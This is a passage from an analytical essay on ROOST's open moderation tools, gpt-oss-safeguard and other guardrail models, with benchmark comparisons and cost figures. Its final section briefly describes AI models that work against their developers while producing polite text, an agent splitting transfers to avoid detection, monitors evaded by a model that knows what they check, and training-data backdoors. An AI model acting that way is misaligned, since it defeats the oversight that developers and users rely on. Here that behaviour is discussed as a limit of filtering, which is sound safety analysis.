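A shared list or classifier also spreads its maker's judgments. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek used the term "content cartels" in 2020 for arrangements in which platforms decide together what to remove, with little outside scrutiny. According to Proteus, this could happen unintentionally. Because shared databases are expensive to build, services might all default to whichever was easiest to get, and its contents would become a standard for the whole internet.

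CSAM is the easiest case, because it is illegal almost everywhere regardless of context. Terrorist content is harder, because it has no universal definition and much of it is legal in some places. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a shared hash database of terrorist content for member companies. If someone wrongly adds a news report to such a database, every service that removes matches automatically will delete the report.

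ROOST's *Coop* documentation offers the defence that "The platform owns its policy". Coop does let each service keep its own hash lists, choose its own detectors and send matches to a person for review before removing anything. A service with experienced staff can use these features to disagree with a shared list.

A small service is likely to use whichever detectors its moderation software already supports. For general moderation, Coop's first release offered OpenAI's service, which has its own categories for harassment, violence and self-harm. If hundreds of small forums accepted its scores at the same threshold, OpenAI would in practice be deciding what counts as a violation on all of them. Coop would have made OpenAI's rules the convenient choice, even though ROOST wrote none of them. Models that apply a policy written by each forum could reduce this problem, as could a wider choice of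 detectors, provided small services have time to compare them.

### When an open licence is not enough

*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) gives another reason not to judge a tool by its licence. It divides openness into three parts, and having one does not guarantee the others: the properties of a release, such as its licence; the actions it makes possible, such as modifying the system; and the effects people want from it, such as autonomy. The paper is about AI systems in general, not ROOST, and does not argue that open code is unsafe.

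Paris and Rismani illustrate this with an imaginary language model for a minority dialect. Its makers release everything under a permissive licence, but the community may lack the money, skills or legal freedom to adapt it. Some may not know that "open source" means they can change it. Even if local institutions adapt it at first, they may be unable to maintain it without the original developer. Paris and Rismani borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of the whole system and not just of single parts.

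The argument applies well to Coop. Its licence lets a forum change the code, but a forum with no programmer can't. ROOST promises "no hidden logic", which is true of Coop itself but not of the score it receives from Google or OpenAI. A forum could also inspect every line and still miss abuse because it set a threshold badly or had nobody on duty at the weekend. ROOST's simpler installation and community support help a service use the code, but the service still has to find reviewers and set sensible thresholds.

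### The comparison with cybersecurity

François repeated Newton's suggestion that ROOST could change trust and safety the way open-source tools changed cybersecurity in the 1990s. Good precedents include Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. It has lasted because companies that depend on it pay engineers to improve it.

Snort, an open-source program first released in 1998, is a closer parallel to Osprey. It checks network traffic against rules describing known attacks. Sharing the engine worked well, but the rules need constant updating, and Snort's owner, Cisco, sells the newest ones by subscription and gives them to other registered users 30 days later. Something similar could happen in trust and safety, with free engines and consoles but expensive or restricted detection.

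Making code public does not ensure that enough people check it. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, an open-source encryption program, when researchers disclosed its Heartbleed flaw in April 2014. A missing length check let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for about two years, but the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Khan draws a similar lesson from the later flaw in Log4j, another widely used open-source component, where a few developers carried too much of the responsibility. She still thinks openness helps, because many contributors can respond once somebody finds a flaw.

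Heartbleed shows that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. It isn't evidence that closed code is safer, though, because outside researchers found the flaw and everyone could then install the fix. A serious flaw in Coop could expose abuse reports and users' private messages at every service running it, and each service would have to install a fix itself.

The comparison also fails because the problems defenders are trying to fix are different. Heartbleed was a bug, and the attack stopped working on a server once its operator installed the corrected version. A spammer whom Osprey blocks can change the message, the domain or the account and try again. Security engineers also agreed that leaking passwords was a fault, whereas two forums can reasonably disagree about whether to remove the same insult.

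## How the argument extends to generative AI

ROOST's supporters connect online platforms with generative AI in three ways. The simplest is that AI gives platforms more abuse to deal with, including newly generated images that are on no hash list. ROOST's *open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* refers to "the growing challenges of AI-driven online harms". This growth is plausible, but it is relevant only to platforms.

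AI models can also do some of the moderating, by reading posts that would otherwise wait for a person.

Finally, AI products need screening of their own (premise 5). A developer may want to check what users type, what the model answers and what data it learns from. Developers call a check on a model's inputs or outputs a guardrail. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the French AI company Mistral built its classifier Shieldstral to screen its fine-tuning data and to moderate its models' inputs and outputs.

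One moderation model can often serve both platforms and AI products, because checking a post against a forum's rules is much like checking a chatbot's reply against a developer's rules. This is the best reason to think ROOST's argument extends to generative AI. But chatbot conversations are usually private, so no other user can report a bad reply, and developers rely more on automatic checks. Developers have an advantage over forums, though, because they can withhold a bad reply before anyone sees it.

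### The Columbia Convening

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 AI experts and practitioners to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025, four months after ROOST's launch. Its co-authors include ROOST's president, its head of product and Ayah Bdeir, who co-wrote the Mozilla post that states premise 5. The proceedings therefore give a fuller account of ROOST's reasoning but don't provide independent support for it.

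François and colleagues found that developers of AI safety tools were duplicating one another's work and that the tools often did not work together. This made safety measures slower and more expensive to deploy. Developers using open models had a particular problem because they often have to find and connect their own filters, whereas closed models rented through an online service usually come with some.

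Filters did exist, though, so the Mozilla post's claim that organisations using AI lack even basic tools is too strong, much as ROOST's similar claim about small platforms was. The proceedings compare twenty filters, counting different sizes of the same model separately. Thirteen worked only in English, and all but one handled only text. A developer could download a filter for free, but lacked a standard way to compare them and clear guidance on using them, and so might not know which to choose or whether it worked in Portuguese.

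The convening's broader claim is that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model. Two companies might use the same model, one in a homework helper for teenagers and the other in a reference tool for pharmacists. An answer about lethal doses would be dangerous in the first product and routine in the second, and the model may have no information about which product it is in. Somebody, usually the developer, has to set the rules for each product, filter inputs and outputs, and decide what happens when content is flagged. ROOST's tools can help with this work even when the model is carefully trained.

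The model still matters. If a filter stops 90% of harmful replies, ten will reach users when the model produces 100 of them, but only one when it produces ten. François and colleagues call the choice of model the first step in building an application.

### How a policy-following model works

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI, one of ROOST's funders, released gpt-oss-safeguard, which it had tested with ROOST and others. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

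An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. It is not given the rules behind the labels, so a developer who changes the rules has to train it again. A policy-following model takes the rules as input each time it is used. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer gives the model a written policy and some content, and the model returns a label and its reasoning.

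Suppose two people run a homework chatbot for teenagers. They write a one-page self-harm policy with three labels:

- "Allowed" covers suicide as a subject in literature, history or the news.
- "Distress" covers users who may be at risk.
- "Dangerous" covers requests for methods of self-harm, and any reply that supplies a method or encourages the user.

A student writes that she can't see the point of going on. The company's server sends her message to gpt-oss-safeguard with the policy, and the model labels it "distress" and explains why. The model does nothing else, since OpenAI leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use its conclusions. Here, the company's own code displays a crisis line and instructs the chatbot to respond supportively. The server then sends the chatbot's draft reply to gpt-oss-safeguard, with the policy and the conversation so far. If the model labels the draft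 "dangerous", the code discards it and shows a message the company prepared in advance.

A week later, the model labels an essay question about *Romeo and Juliet* as "distress". The company adds a sentence about set texts to the policy, and the new wording applies from the next message. With an ordinary classifier, the company would have had to collect examples of essay questions and retrain it.

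The explanations help with this kind of repair but aren't fully reliable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include hallucinated content and may not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. The company should treat an explanation as a clue to what went wrong and test its new wording on other messages. The model also reads only text, so a chatbot that accepts photos needs another filter for them.

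### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI reports most of its results as F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot, the larger model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. A small team therefore seems to lose little by running the cheaper model. But OpenAI applied its own policies to its own dataset, so the first score is weak evidence about how well the model would apply a stranger's.

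In a harder test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, because small error rates add up. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Still, the homework company would be wise to test its self-harm policy by itself before adding five others.

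OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the model, especially on complex risks, and that the model can be too slow and costly to run on everything a platform receives. OpenAI handles this internally by using small, fast classifiers to select which content a similar reasoning model processes. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the computing power in some of its recent launches.

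### Independent tests

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems for supervising language models, though not all of them on every test. None of the researchers sells guardrails. The content moderation tests used 1,400 messages to a chatbot, 1,100 of them harmful, and 1,300 pairs of messages and replies, 1,000 of them harmful. The harmful items covered subjects such as weapons, privacy and self-harm.

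The table below compares the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard with two other open-weight models, Qwen3Guard and Ministral, and with OpenAI's free moderation service. Each cell gives the result for messages, then for replies.

| System | Harmful items detected | Self-harm items detected | False alarms | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% / 90.2% | 86.5% / 87.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.51 / 0.52 |
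| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 94.9% / 95.8% | 91.0% / 91.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.19 / 0.13 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% / 96.1% | 96.2% / 94.4% | 1.7% / 6.9% | 0.43 / 0.44 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% / 69.9% | 87.4% / 84.0% | 2.3% / 0.7% | 0.34 / 0.32 |

Overall, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better than OpenAI's older free service, but the two were about equal on self-harm, the category the homework company cares about most. With only 100 harmful items per category, differences of a few points mean little. Ministral's high scores may be inflated, since a related Mistral model wrote many of the test items. The researchers had another model paraphrase those items to remove this advantage, but couldn't be certain that it worked.

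The cost is low for a small service. At the prices Waibl and colleagues paid, checking 10,000 messages and 10,000 replies with gpt-oss-safeguard would cost about $1.80 a day. A long policy would add to that because the model processes it with every check. A 3,000-word policy is roughly 4,000 tokens, the units of text providers charge for, and processing it 20,000 times would add about $5.60 a day.

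These tests are easier than real use. The items were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, almost all were in English, and the researchers did not test attacks spread over several turns. There were no false alarms among the 300 harmless items in each set, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.3%. The benchmark covers general categories of harm, so it doesn't measure how well gpt-oss-safeguard follows a developer's own policy.

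In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested general-purpose models on Bluesky's policy. They collected 4,000 posts from the platform, including 1,000 chosen at random. Two researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave the models up to 3,014 words of policy and asked them to label the same posts.

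On the random posts, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for Google's closed Gemini 3.5. Bluesky's deployed moderation system scored 0.22. It flagged no harmless posts but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta trained on fixed categories, scored 0.14 and still trailed when given Bluesky's full policy. Llama Guard was the only specialised safety model in the comparison, so the study doesn't show how gpt-oss-safeguard would have done.

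Majumdar and colleagues found that adding specific rules and exceptions to a policy's bare definitions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. A developer whose whole policy is "no self-harm content" will probably get poor results even from a good model.

### Whether an open model is good enough

The scores on Bluesky are much lower mainly because harm is rare there and often ambiguous. The researchers judged only 2.7% of the random posts to be harmful. Gemma 4 caught 67% of them, but only 42% of its flags were correct. On a forum with 10,000 similar posts a day, it would flag about 430 posts, of which 180 would be harmful and 250 harmless, and it would miss another 90 harmful posts. These figures are rough because the 1,000 random posts contained so few harmful ones. A forum that deleted everything the model flagged would delete more harmless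 posts than harmful ones. If moderators could review the 430 flagged posts each day, though, they would not have to read the other 9,570.

For the homework chatbot, an open model is good enough as a first check. A false "distress" label does little more than show a student a crisis line she didn't need, so the company can flag messages generously. But the model shouldn't be the only protection, because gpt-oss-safeguard misses about one in eight self-harm messages and a similar share of harmful replies, according to figures from Waibl and colleagues. If these errors were independent, fewer than 2% of dangerous exchanges would get past both checks. The real share is probably higher, because a model that misclassifies a coded question may well misclassify the answer too.

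Checking replies can also make a chatbot feel slower. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes in a comparison made with the chipmaker NVIDIA that developers can often check the user's message while the main model is already working. To check the reply, they may have to hold back text that would otherwise appear word by word.

### A guardrail for suicide prevention

A developer can also use a model built for a single risk. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, announced a partnership with ROOST in June 2026 and released a pilot version of its Suicide Prevention Guardrail on 9 July. The guardrail checks whether a chatbot's reply gives harmful guidance about suicide or handles a young person's distress carelessly. Mila (2026) argues that general filters can miss these cases, especially when users write in coded language or test a chatbot's boundaries.

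ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held out of training. On a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, the guardrail caught about 89% of the harmful replies. The second result is more informative, because synthetic test examples often resemble the synthetic examples a model was trained on. Neither set consists of real conversations, and ROOST lists testing on real chatbot output as future work. ROOST also says that the guardrail consistently catches more suicide assistance than general-purpose guardrails do, which would justify a separate tool if the same is true in real use.

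The pilot reviews one reply at a time. "That sounds like a good plan" is harmless after a question about revision but terrible after a description of a suicide attempt, and a filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. Mila plans tools that review longer conversations and the user's messages. It also warns that the guardrail does not replace crisis support or human review.

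### Choosing and combining models

ROOST distributes the guardrail through the ROOST Model Community, which it launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard. Practitioners can also share test results and advice there with the people who made the models. Several additions have addressed speed. In May, ROOST (2026) welcomed Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B as a policy-following classifier that is quick and cheap enough to run at scale. In October, Musubi, another maker of safety models, contributed PolicyLM, which reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories. PolicyLM is fast enough for live chat because it doesn't write out its reasoning, but this leaves a developer with less information when it makes a mistake.

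Small teams need help choosing among so many models. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a joint guide in which ROOST and Musubi advise teams to ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. The guide meets a need raised by developers at the Columbia Convening, who had wanted a practical "cookbook". Musubi has an interest in which model teams choose, but testing models on one's own policy is a good safeguard against vendors' claims, including Musubi's.

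The guide also covers routing, in which a small model checks every message and sends the doubtful ones to a larger model. If the small model passes on 5% of 100,000 messages, the larger one processes only 5,000. However, the larger model cannot catch harmful messages that the small one fails to pass on. If the small model catches 95% of harmful messages and the larger one recognises 89% of those, the pair catches about 85%, which is less than either would alone. OpenAI therefore sets its small classifiers to catch as much as possible, and accepts that they will pass on many harmless messages.

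### Where content filtering stops

The Mozilla post calls ROOST's work "open source AI safety for everyone". "AI safety" often includes problems that ROOST's tools don't address, and François and colleagues explicitly left some of them out. They considered simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and misuse by people with little skill, but not highly capable attackers, such as those who plant hidden behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data.

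Content filters also do little about a model that pursues its own aims. A filter looks for text in forbidden categories, so it could miss a model that writes polite text while working against its developer through its actions. Waibl and colleagues based part of their list of harms on four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for AI, but they left out one, loss of control, as "not applicable" to the systems they were testing.

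Harmless-looking steps can be a problem even without any hidden aim. François and colleagues describe a banking agent, an AI system allowed to check a customer's balances, create payment templates and schedule transfers. It schedules three transfers of $9,999 for the middle of the night instead of one of $30,000, which the bank would flag. A filter that examines each step separately would approve them all. The proceedings call for classifiers that examine the whole sequence, which would help in this case but be less useful against a model that had information about what they detect.

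The most basic limit is that whoever runs an open-weight model can leave out the filter. A forum can also decline to install Coop, but its members would notice the abuse and could leave. Someone running a chatbot at home to write scam messages is both operator and abuser, and has no reason to install a guardrail. A company that offers a closed model as a service can at least apply its filters to every customer. Researchers are working on safeguards inside the weights that resist removal, and the proceedings list one such method, but guardrails like gpt-oss-safeguard are separate programs that the operator has to choose to run.

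François and colleagues reply that the debate about open models concentrates too much on people who mean harm. They think casual misuse, premature deployment and the mistakes of well-meaning developers account for many of today's most pressing AI risks. If so, voluntary tools can do a lot of good, because these developers would use a working filter if they had one. This is plausible, and it fits the homework company well. But the research cited for it found that safety evaluations cover many social harms poorly, which doesn't show how much harm well-meaning developers cause. And even if everyday harm is a large share of the total, rare attacks by skilled people are no less serious.

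Content filters also can't catch some of the everyday failures that the proceedings describe. Medical transcription tools have invented treatments that no doctor mentioned, and rules about hate speech or self-harm don't cover such errors. A few of the twenty filters check a model's statements against source documents, but the source for a transcript is the recording, so somebody at the clinic may still have to listen to it.
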